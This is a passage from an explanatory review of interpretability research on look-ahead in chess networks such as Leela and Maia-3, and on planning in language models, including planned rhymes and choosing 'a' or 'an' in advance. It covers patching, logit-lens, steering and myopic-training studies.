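These interventions show that BT4 combines facts about attack and defence sensibly. They do not demonstrate look-ahead, because they concern a checkmate in one move and all the facts involved hold on the current board. A systematic search would also have found the checkmate at its first step. In another case, in the paper's appendix, the features do recover the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues reported.

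Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most important features for the network's two top-ranked moves. They divided the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set. The last column converts the average of this ratio into an approximate number of shared features.

| Positions | Overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Network confident in one move | 1.63% | 3 |
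| Network undecided | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves by the same piece | 13.7% | 24 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.17% | less than 1 |

Features for the same move also affected each other far more than features for different moves did. In confident positions, the average effect was 67.1% for the same move and 1.8% for different moves. The researchers call this parallel reasoning, meaning that the network works on several candidate moves at once and largely separately.

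The separation arises partly because the output layer computes each move's logit from that move's starting and destination squares. By the last layer, nearly all the important information is on those two squares. The low overlap also fits pattern recognition, with one set of patterns supporting a queen move and another supporting a pawn move. The weak effects between candidate moves suggest that the network does little to compare them before the final softmax.

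### The objection from familiar patterns

All these results might come from a network that has learned to recognise whole combinations, as the LessWrong user p.b. argued in comments on Jenner's post, using the same puzzle. A network could learn that Ng6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, another white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it could learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can return to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

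A network that relied on patterns would also need information about whether h4 is available to the rook, so patching h4 would damage its choice of move just as it damages Leela's. In p.b.'s view, the experiments show that the network has the necessary information, but not how it obtained it. A network that really looked ahead would play through the line and find a blocking bishop that a pattern-based network would miss, even if that defence never appeared in its training data.

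Jenner replied that the two explanations lie on a continuum. A rule might apply only to a rook on h4, to a rook anywhere on the h-file, to all rook checkmates, or even to a rook trapping a queen. The more cases one mechanism covers, the more it resembles an algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to attention heads that work across many kinds of positions. According to p.b., applying a broad pattern is still pattern recognition, and real calculation means working through positions the network has not learned to recognise.

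In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a LessWrong post from September 2024, p.b. used Leela's value head to test for learned search. If the network chooses the first move of a checkmating line because it has found the checkmate, its value head should also rate a win as almost certain. From about 194,000 composed chess problems, p.b. selected 1,895 with only one winning move. Leela chose that move in slightly more than half of them.

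Leela's estimates of its winning chances were too low for a player who had found the win. They averaged around 40% in the problems it solved and 30% in those it missed, and hardly depended on the length of the checkmate. Longer checkmates were also no harder for Leela, though they would be for a person or a search program. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the estimate fell almost to zero, even where Leela had chosen the winning move. p.b. concluded from this that deliberate calculation contributes little to Leela's strength, but accepted that the network might occasionally look ahead.

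Jenner replied under the post that composed problems are probably too hard for Leela, which may often choose the right first move because the move looks natural. The original study had removed puzzles in which a weak network could find the move that way. According to p.b., such a filter would have invited the complaint that the test contained only puzzles chosen to defeat networks. Jenner also agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength.

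In the conference version of Jenner's study, the same squares and links were important when the researchers measured the value head's estimate of winning instead of the probability of the correct move. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds of winning by 0.49. On the puzzles in that study, the choice of move and the evaluation therefore depend on some of the same information about the line. This result is compatible with the finding on composed problems if Leela looks ahead along short, forcing lines and relies on general impressions in the composed problems.

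Another way to test the objection is to give a network positions it cannot have memorised. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a board-input model with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's moves. They removed every training position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. The model solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. The unfamiliar puzzles were slightly shorter on average, which may have made them easier, but the small difference still rules out recall of whole positions.

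The model performed worse with larger changes. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished third in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, it chose Stockfish's preferred move only 2% of the time. Success on the puzzles shows that the model's patterns are flexible enough to transfer, but it doesn't require look-ahead, because familiar tactics can work the same way when there is an extra queen elsewhere on the board.

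Interventions need equally careful controls. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) examines how another Stockfish-trained transformer represents pins, in which a piece cannot move because it shields its king. Editing the direction for pins changed the model's evaluations. But editing the direction for a broader concept, a king in line with a long-range piece, had a larger effect at the same strength, although the two directions were almost perpendicular. The model's recommended move rarely changed in either case.

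A comparable control for Leela would use tactically important squares outside the best line. In the example, these could be other empty squares from which a white piece would attack Black's king. If patching them had as much effect as patching h4, the network would be responding to attacking chances in general. The existing comparison with the most influential of 61 other squares makes this less likely, but it doesn't group squares by their role on the board.

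The most direct test would require control over the training data. In the discussion of Jenner's post, p.b. proposed removing one type of checkmate from the examples used to train a network to recognise forced wins, while keeping it in those used to train the network to choose moves. A network that looked ahead could still recognise the win by following its own moves to the end. Jenner expected a network to pass this test for a narrow type of checkmate, but was much less sure about a broad one, such as all checkmates along the back rank.

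## When the last layers discard a correct move

Jenner and colleagues focused on puzzles that Leela solves. Leela gets some other puzzles wrong even though one of its intermediate layers ranks the correct move first. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined these failures in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, posted in 2025, then expanded and renamed *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* in November 2026. The failures matter for the question of look-ahead because a network could use a future move to find the correct move and still play a different one.

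### Adapting the logit lens to Leela

The ordinary logit lens does not work on Leela because the network normalises its vectors at a different point. GPT-2 normalises a copy of the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward step and leaves the stream itself alone until the end. Leela normalises the stream after every addition:

$$h' = \text{LN}\big(\alpha h + \text{Attn}(h)\big), \qquad h'' = \text{LN}\big(\alpha h' + \text{FF}(h')\big),$$

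where $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34. A vector taken after layer 10 would normally go through eight more normalisations in layers 11 to 14, and each of them strengthens some of the 768 entries and weakens others. Without these steps, the output part of the network would receive a vector in the wrong format.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore let the vector continue through the remaining layers, but set everything that attention and the feed-forward networks would add to zero. Each remaining step reduces to

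$$h \to \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the current vector and $\gamma$ holds the learned scales. The constant $\alpha$ drops out because dividing by $\sigma$ cancels it. The researchers also left out the learned constants $\beta$ that normalisation usually adds. Keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

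The vectors for all 64 squares then go to Leela's normal output, which scores the moves and removes the illegal ones. Every reading is therefore a set of probabilities for legal moves, even when taken before the first layer. The researchers did not use a tuned lens because it is trained to match the final layer, and they were looking for disagreement.

Because the later attention is switched off, a reading includes only information that has already reached the move's squares. In the earlier example, if the vector at h4 contains the reason Ng6 is strong, the reading for Ng6 can't reflect it until a head such as L12H12 has carried it to g6. A low score in an early layer may therefore mean that the relevant information is still on another square.

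### Playing strength by depth

Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each layer chooses moves by having the readings play against each other. Every reading played its top-ranked move, and each pair played 400 games from 200 standard openings. Leela's layers are numbered from 0, so the reading after layer 14 is that of the full network.

| Reading after | Input | L0 | L2 | L5 | L10 | L11 | L12 | L13 | Full network |
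|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 351 | 609 | 730 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Strength rises by 642 points up to L5, by only 89 over the next five layers, and by another 1,186 from L10 to the output. The last layer alone adds 598 points, nearly a third of the total. An advantage of that size gives an expected score of about 97%, while L10's advantage over L5 gives only about 63%.

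The layers in the middle plateau may compute facts about the position that affect the choice of move only in later layers, so the plateau does not mean that they do little. Jenner's patching results, in which the destination of a future move becomes important in the middle layers, fit this explanation.

The researchers also ran the readings as bots on Lichess, where they could play only against other bots. In October 2026, their blitz ratings were 946 for L11, 1205 for L12, 1482 for L13 and 2099 for the full network. The late improvement therefore also appears outside a tournament in which the layers play each other.

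### Move rankings settle late

Playing strength improves from layer to layer, but the move probabilities do not shift steadily towards their final values. In the Ng6 puzzle, Leela's most probable move from L4 to L8 is a rook move that attacks Black's queen, with a probability of 69% at L4. The knight sacrifice becomes the most probable move at L9 with only 15%, rises to 53% at L12, falls to 33% at L13 and ends at 71%.

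To compare whole rankings, Sandmann and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of legal moves, it checks whether two rankings put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ in the opposite order,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Identical rankings give a $\tau$ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The researchers calculated $\tau$ between each layer's ranking and the final one in 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. The median was negative in the early layers and stayed low until about L12, then rose sharply. The results were almost the same when they included only moves that ranked in the top five at some layer. In the English-language GPT-2 models, by contrast, the correlation rose almost linearly with depth.

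The probability that a layer gives to the network's final top move also rises late. Its median is near zero in the first layers, grows gradually, then climbs more steeply from about L12. But the probability varies a lot between positions, and in some, even the early layers give that move 60% to 80%.

Playing strength can rise from layer to layer even while the move rankings are unstable, because a layer can improve on the previous one by replacing a terrible top-ranked move with a merely bad one. Neither move has to be the one the network finally chooses.

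### Puzzles that Leela solves and then forgets

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not at the output. They found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they tested, including networks with 10 layers instead of 15 and with vectors of 256 or 512 numbers.

For a detailed analysis, they searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles for difficult lines of at least three moves. A weak network had to give the correct first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. The full network had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%, which showed that it could continue correctly once the first move was played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same filters left 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

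In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, Leela replaces it with a quiet move. In one example, Black's queen can capture on f1 and force checkmate on the next move. The table gives the probabilities in per cent.

| Black's move | L0 | L6 | L11 | L12 | L13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (correct) | 45.7 | 47.9 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
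| Queen takes h2 | 23.8 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen takes g3 | 15.0 | 12.3 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

According to Stockfish, every move except the capture on f1 leaves Black behind by the equivalent of more than four pawns. Leela's final choice, retreating the queen to c8, is therefore a serious mistake.

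The correct move already ranks first at L0, probably because the early layers score queen captures highly in general, rather than because the first layer has detected the checkmate. The next two moves in L0's ranking are also queen captures, and both lose. L12 is the first layer to separate the good capture from the bad ones, so its ranking is better evidence of calculation. A puzzle still counts as forgotten if an early layer got it right only by scoring forcing moves highly and the final output is wrong.

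The last layers can also discard a correct move by a small margin. In a puzzle with a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate, the correct move finished at 35.99% and a pawn move at 36.12%.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

The look-ahead tests gave similar results on forgotten and solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching, replacing the vector at the third move's destination lowered the correct move's score further than 95% of comparable patches to random squares did. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones.

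It is harder to show that look-ahead produced the correct answer at the intermediate layer. Sandmann and colleagues tested 2,068 puzzles that passed the patching test and had the correct move in the lead at L13. When they cut the single link in L12H12, the correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of the puzzles. This rose to 44.4% when they also cut the corresponding link in a layer 13 head. When they instead cut all of L12H12's other links, the correct move lost its lead in 9.8%.

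The researchers treat these shares as lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes. So look-ahead seems to contribute to the intermediate answer in at least a substantial minority of the puzzles. In the others, the network could have used another route or matched a familiar pattern.

In a forgotten puzzle, a network can play the wrong move even though it represented the winning line. These results therefore make a wrong move weaker evidence against look-ahead. Some of the composed problems that Leela failed in p.b.'s test could be forgotten puzzles.

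Leela's evaluation of the forgotten positions is also wrong. Its value head gives the player to move an average winning chance of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in the solved puzzles. After the correct move is played, the estimate rises to 75.6%. The network therefore usually detects the win one move later, but what it computes before the move is played has little effect on its final choice or its evaluation.

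### Where the correct move loses its lead

The correct move leads in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles after L13, and in 63.4% after the attention step of the last layer. After the final step, the last feed-forward layer, the share is zero because the researchers selected puzzles where the model's output is wrong. The last feed-forward layer therefore removes the correct move from the lead in nearly two thirds of the puzzles. In the rest, the move has already lost its lead. In the example with the capture on f1, most of the fall in probability occurs within layer 13.

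The last layer still improves play overall, adding 598 Elo points. A sample containing only wrong outputs will make it look harmful. Among solved puzzles, however, L13 ranks the correct move first in only 76.7%, and the last layer corrects the rest.

### A late preference for safe moves

Because Leela so often replaces forcing moves with quiet ones, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers favour safety. They measured this with formulas from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the program whose human-written evaluation has separate terms for features such as king safety and threats. If $c(s)$ is the value of one such term in position $s$, and move $m$ leads to position $s_m$, then layer $\ell$'s preference for that concept is

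$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big],$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to the move. This is the average change in the term if the layer chose its moves at random according to its own probabilities.

Suppose a quiet move improves the king's safety by 20 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 30. If a layer gives the quiet move a probability of 40% and the sacrifice 60%, the preference for king safety at that layer is $0.4 \times 20 - 0.6 \times 30 = -10$. If a later layer changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the preference rises to $+15$.

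In 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers tended to favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This change could simply be part of playing better. The late layers play much better than the middle ones, and strong players pay attention to their opponent's threats. The measure also stops after one move, so a sacrifice that forces checkmate may look reckless. The researchers had to change the preference to find out whether it causes the failures.

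### Steering against safety

Sandmann and colleagues calculated how a small change to the residual stream at each layer would affect a concept preference at the output. Averaging this over positions and squares gave one direction $v$ of length 1 for each concept and layer. They then added a multiple of it to the vectors at all 64 squares:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, n_\ell\, v,$$

where $n_\ell$ is the average length of the vectors at that layer. Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and a negative value reduces the preference. They chose the strength on a random half of 10,000 general puzzles, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

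The best edit lowered the weight Leela puts on reducing the opponent's threats. At L13, it raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. With one fixed strength, Leela solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles in the larger collection, none of which had been used to choose it. Edits along random directions had much smaller effects.

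In the general set, the edit let Leela solve 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. It may therefore work partly by pushing Leela towards forcing moves, which are usually correct in puzzles.

The researchers tested this explanation by measuring how closely each concept tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that tracked these move types more closely tended to work better for steering, but three of the four safety-related concepts worked considerably better than this relationship predicted. Safety, as Stockfish's formulas define it, therefore seems to matter beyond a bias toward certain types of move, though the two effects are hard to separate.

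Editing an early layer was almost as effective. An edit at L2 that made Leela put more emphasis on exposing the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1%, though Leela then failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the forgotten puzzles that this edit recovered, the probability of the correct move hardly changed in the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the improvement (in log odds) came in the last layer. The early edit seems to have worked mainly by weakening the late reversal, and much less by helping the network find the move.

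All these tests use puzzles, where bold moves are usually correct. Testing the edited network in full games would show whether the same change leads to reckless moves in ordinary positions.

### The training target favours the discarded move

Leela learns from search results, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the search also rejects the correct moves that the late layers discard. They ran the search from Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle. On average, it devoted 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and it ranked that move first in 99.4% of the puzzles. By the measure used in training, L13 was closer to these search results than the final output was in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones.

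The target therefore does not cause the mistakes in these positions. The positions probably never occurred in training, and the researchers suggest that a preference that helps in typical games persists in unusual positions where it does harm.

When Leela runs as a complete chess program, search corrects most of the errors. The next table gives the percentage of puzzles in which the normal program and a version that takes its move probabilities from L13 each play the correct first move. The search budget is the number of positions the program may examine.

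| Search budget | Forgotten, full network | Forgotten, L13 | Solved, full network | Solved, L13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 100.0 | 76.7 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| 128 | 92.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 2,048 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With a small budget, the last layer's mistakes delay the discovery of the correct move. With a large one, they hardly matter.

The researchers have not found the mechanism that implements the safety preference. Their interventions cover only one network, and Stockfish's formulas may not match the concepts that Leela uses. They also can't tell whether the late reversals come from chess, from Leela's unusual normalisation or from something common to many networks. A Leela network that normalises like GPT-2 would help distinguish these explanations, but none exists.

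### Why the LCB model's early readings look closer to its output

In the LCB model, the early readings seem to resemble the output far more than they do in Leela. Davis and Sukthankar found a median cosine similarity of 92% by layer 9 of 12, whereas Leela's rankings stay almost unrelated to the final one until about L12, with L14 the last layer. Much of this contrast could arise because one measure is cosine similarity and the other compares rankings. The two networks are fairly similar in when the favourite takes the lead. The LCB model's final favourite typically emerges in the last three of its 12 layers, and the probability of Leela's final favourite rises most steeply in the last three of its 15.

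An early layer can agree with the final layer on the best moves and still correlate poorly with it over all moves. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and an early layer ranks the best five exactly as the final layer does but the other 25 in reverse order. Precision at 5 is 1, but $\tau$ is −0.38, because 135 of the 435 pairs of moves are in the same order and 300 are in the opposite order. Restricting the calculation to moves that were in the top five at some layer only partly solves this problem, because the top fives of 16 different readings may include many moves that the output ranks very low.

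Part of the contrast comes from illegal options, which can raise the LCB model's cosine similarity. Leela's output excludes them from every reading, leaving only the harder task of ranking the legal moves. Half of the LCB readings also concern only where a chosen piece goes, while Leela ranks complete moves.

The choice of positions may matter too, since the LCB readings come only from openings. The puzzles where Leela's last layers discard a correct move come from a collection of tactical positions, but Leela's move rankings also settle only in the late layers on positions from ordinary engine games. The use of puzzles therefore can't explain the difference in rankings, but the use of openings still could. Reading Leela's layers during the first five moves of ordinary games would test this.

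Another difference is that the LCB model imitates people, while Leela imitates a search. Common human moves may be easy to predict from simple patterns, while the move a search prefers may depend on facts the network computes late. But imitating people does not guarantee early agreement. In the blog post *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* (2026), Litman applied the logit lens to 500 knight forks in the smallest version of Maia-3, which also imitates people. The fork's score most often crossed a chosen threshold after the attention step of layer 5, the sixth of eight layers, and layer 7 usually raised it further.

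Litman's result covers only the score of one good move, not the rest of the ranking. The threshold was somewhat arbitrary, and the network imitated players rated 2700. Still, the result shows that a good move's score can rise in the late layers of a network that was not trained on search results.

Whether discarding a correct move counts as a failure also depends on the training target. If a late layer of the LCB model replaced a checkmate with a popular blunder, the change would fit that model's training target, but the same change in Leela would be an error. Counting forgotten puzzles in the LCB model would therefore require comparing its output with the moves people played as well as with the best move.

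The two lenses also differ. Davis and Sukthankar apparently used only the output matrix, while Leela's vectors go through the remaining normalisations and then an output network that combines information from two squares. The steady rise in playing strength shows that Leela's readings contain information about good moves, but they may omit some of what the layer has computed.

Maia-3 and Leela would make a better pair for isolating the effect of the training target, because both take the board as input and have related designs. Applying the same lens and measures to both networks, on the same positions, would remove most of the other differences.

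## Whether a model trained to predict moves plans ahead

Evidence that Leela looks ahead does not settle whether the LCB model does. Davis and Sukthankar write that the LCB model's last five layers "likely play a role in long-term strategy", but their study could not test this. It covered only openings, which a model can play by continuing familiar sequences. It also measured only agreement with the final output, so a layer that promotes a move because it is popular would score the same as one that promotes it because of the moves that could follow. The late layers could also be doing something else, such as adjusting to the players' skill.

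### What would count as planning

Researchers who study language models have proposed definitions of planning that carry over to chess. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word (forward planning) and a context that leads up to the word (backward planning). After reading "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the first condition holds. The second probably fails, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

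In the earlier puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6 so that a rook can checkmate on h4. A model that planned this would represent the rook's move while predicting the knight's. Removing that representation should make the model less likely to predict the knight move. If the game followed the same line anyway, the model should also be less likely to predict the rook move.

To show that the model plans ahead, an experiment must also rule out simpler explanations. Once White's knight and bishop have left g1 and f1, White often castles within a few moves, so a probe could predict castling from the position of the pieces alone. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its later outputs, even though the task needs no planning.

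*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) uses good controls to study an image model that draws its next move on a picture of a chessboard. The researchers trained probes on 20,000 puzzles to predict the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They left out the squares of earlier moves in the line, since a probe could otherwise succeed by finding the mark the model was about to draw. The probes predicted both future moves better than any baseline, including one that received the board and the correct first move. The future moves were easiest to read midway through the network. This is good evidence that the model represents future moves, but a probe cannot show that the model uses them to choose its next move.

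### Choosing a piece before its destination

The simplest planning the LCB model could do is within a single move. It predicts the source square first, and a piece is worth moving only if it has a good square to move to. So the model might already represent the destination when it predicts the source.

It doesn't have to. If $g$ is the game so far, the probability of a source square $s$ is a sum over destinations $d$:

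$$p(s \mid g) = \sum_d p(s, d \mid g).$$

Suppose in some position 30% of players move the bishop from f1 to b5, 20% move it to c4, and the rest move another piece. The right probability for f1 as the starting square is 50%. A network could reach this figure by weighing the two bishop moves, or by learning directly that about half of the moves in such positions start from f1. If a black pawn on a6 made b5 unattractive, both kinds of network could lower their score for f1, so we could not tell them apart by their predictions.

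A researcher could use an intervention to test whether the model weighs the two bishop moves or has learned only their total. They would train a probe to read the coming destination at the last token before the source, then remove the direction for b5. If the model weighs the two moves, the probability of f1 should fall to about $0.2/0.7 = 29\%$, and if the bishop still leaves f1, it should go to c4. If the model learned only the total, the probability of f1 should stay near 50%. The logit lens can't replace the probe here, because a high score for b5 at this step means that a piece already on b5 might move.

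Hanna and Ameisen ran a very similar experiment in language. They gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

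The researchers used transcoders to find features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Removing these features made the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. Neither change did much when the correct article was "a", which the models favour by default.

A feature for "accountant" might simply point in a direction that raises the score of "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding all the other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passed through intermediate features.

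A second objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that writing "an" only begins that word. Hanna and Ameisen answer that the models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left", where this explanation is less plausible.

The same objection is stronger in chess. A source and a destination are two halves of one move, and a player normally picks both together. If the LCB model represented b5 before outputting f1, it would have selected the whole move before outputting the first half. That would not be look-ahead, which requires representing a later move. The same player's next move begins four tokens after the current source square.

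Toshniwal and colleagues found that the LCB model predicted a legal destination less often when they gave it a randomly chosen piece than when they gave it the piece the player had moved. This could be because the model had already computed a destination for the piece it predicted would move, or because its training data had fewer moves like the random ones.

### Storing information for later tokens

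Training scores the prediction at each token separately, but later tokens attend to earlier vectors, so training can also shape what the model computes at one token to help with later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways an earlier vector can help. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is useless for the next token in order to help with a later one. With breadcrumbs, what the model computes for the next token also happens to help later.

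After the source square f1, for example, the LCB model has to predict where the bishop goes. If it also worked out that White will soon be able to castle, and this didn't help predict the bishop's destination, that would be pre-caching. If it worked out which of the bishop's diagonals are open to predict the destination, and reused this at a later token, that would be a breadcrumb.

Wu and colleagues separate the two by changing the training. Let $\theta_i$ be the copy of the model's weights that acts at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ the error at position $j$. Ordinary training follows

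$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j > i$ train the computation at each position to help later ones. "Myopic" training keeps only the terms with $j = i$. A myopic model can still read vectors from earlier positions, but training hasn't shaped them for later use. The myopia gap, the difference in error between the myopic model and one trained with all the terms, measures how much pre-caching helps.

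The researchers first built a task that requires preparation. At each step the model receives a random number $x$. It usually has to return $x$, but sometimes it must return the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten inputs. A two-layer network can easily compute each sine as its input arrives, but computing all ten at once is hard. Depending on how often the sum was required, the ordinary model's error ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, and the myopic model's from 0.97 to 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

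They then trained the GPT-2 small architecture, which the LCB model shares, on ordinary English.

| Model | Error per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the error by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps about 94% of that benefit, so breadcrumbs explain most of it at this size. The gap between the myopic and ordinary models grew with scale in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

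The gap also depends on the data. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny GPT-2-style models on children's stories. The error was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a much larger gap than in the far bigger GPT-2. Nobody has measured this gap for chess. Training a myopic copy of the LCB model should take little compute, since the original took less than a day on one graphics card.

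Even a large gap in chess would not demonstrate look-ahead. Pre-caching stores information that helps a later prediction, and this could be a plain fact about the board, whereas look-ahead uses a representation of a later move to improve the present prediction. A myopic model could still learn to look ahead, because its training rewards anything that helps it predict the next token.

Rofin and colleagues identify a third way for a model to learn something it does not immediately need. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at others. They call this circuit sharing and found its effects in a GPT-2-style model trained on random Othello games. Probes were less accurate on squares that do not affect which moves are legal next. Training to predict the immediate next move did not measurably contribute to representing these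 squares. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both did, and circuit sharing apparently had the stronger influence.

If a probe could read the destination square while the LCB model is choosing the source square, that would be weak evidence of planning unless an intervention showed that the destination information affects the choice. The model has to compute a destination after every source square, and the same weights run one token earlier, when it is choosing the source. Traces of likely destinations could therefore appear at that point without influencing which source it picks.

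Rofin and colleagues also examined features in Gemma 2, a language model from Google. They trained a linear map to predict words up to a few tokens ahead and checked which features it used. Features that mainly affect later predictions contributed less to this map than features that mainly affect the next one. Most of the information about later words therefore seems to be a by-product of predicting the next word. This result concerns ordinary text, and preparing for later predictions may help more in tactical chess positions.

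### Probes for future moves in move-sequence models

No published study appears to have trained a probe for future moves on a chess model that receives only the list of moves. The closest work is *ChessGPT*, a January 2026 project page by Gillin, who trained a 12-layer model of about 88 million parameters on roughly 40,000 Lichess games, with each move as a single token, and probed it for tactics such as forks and pins.

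The tactic probes did poorly. Each exceeded 50% accuracy at some layer, but for a yes-or-no question that may be little better than guessing. Their average accuracy peaked in a later layer, whereas the board probes peaked around layer 4. Gillin had hoped that a tactic's feature would appear before the tactic arose in the game, which would be closer to look-ahead, but these probes test only for tactics available in the current position. Gillin lists interventions as the next step.

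### Planned rhymes in language models

Language models provide the best evidence about planning in networks trained to predict sequences. Much of it comes from rhyming couplets, because the rhyme falls at a predictable place but the words before it can vary.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the end of the first line, although according to Anthropic they had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

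The intervention changed the last word and the words leading up to it, so this example involved both forward and backward planning. However, the evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, and later studies show that the behaviour is far from universal.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part test for planning. First, a feature must promote a word that the model will write later. Second, subtracting the feature early must change the next word, change at least one word between that word and the later one, and remove the later word from the text. The test excludes cases where the later word already appears in the prompt or where the edit produces nonsense.

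Google's Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed both parts of the test. Features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model seems to have picked the rhyme only at that step.

On programming tasks, the same model sometimes did plan. In one task, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which in Python requires an extra instruction containing the number 1. The model represented that 1 before it wrote the comma that introduces the instruction. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. Of 60 tasks that the model solved, the test showed planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the other 36.

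Hanna and Ameisen also tested couplets and found that Qwen-3 did forward planning but little backward planning. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final rhyme, but the new second line did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old one did.

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues report a more positive result for 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3. They took the average vector at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. This changed the final rhyme and the words before it. Applying the same method at the end of a question changed whether a model wrote "a" or "an" before the answer. In four examples with Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried 59% to 93% of the effect on the words before the rhyme.

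The two studies may disagree because they tested the second line differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line, so only the remaining words could point to the intended rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, which already suggests a rhyme and may hide a small contribution from those words.

Maar and colleagues' vector worked in every model when they added it at the last word of the first line, but at the line break it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Adding it at the last word may change how the model represents that line's final sound, and therefore the rhyme it has to match, rather than a word it has already chosen.

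Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, made this distinction with activation patching. In the largest models of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, although replacing the vector at the rhyme word, the last word of the first line, worked well. These two models still relied on that word and did not use the rhyme information at the line break.

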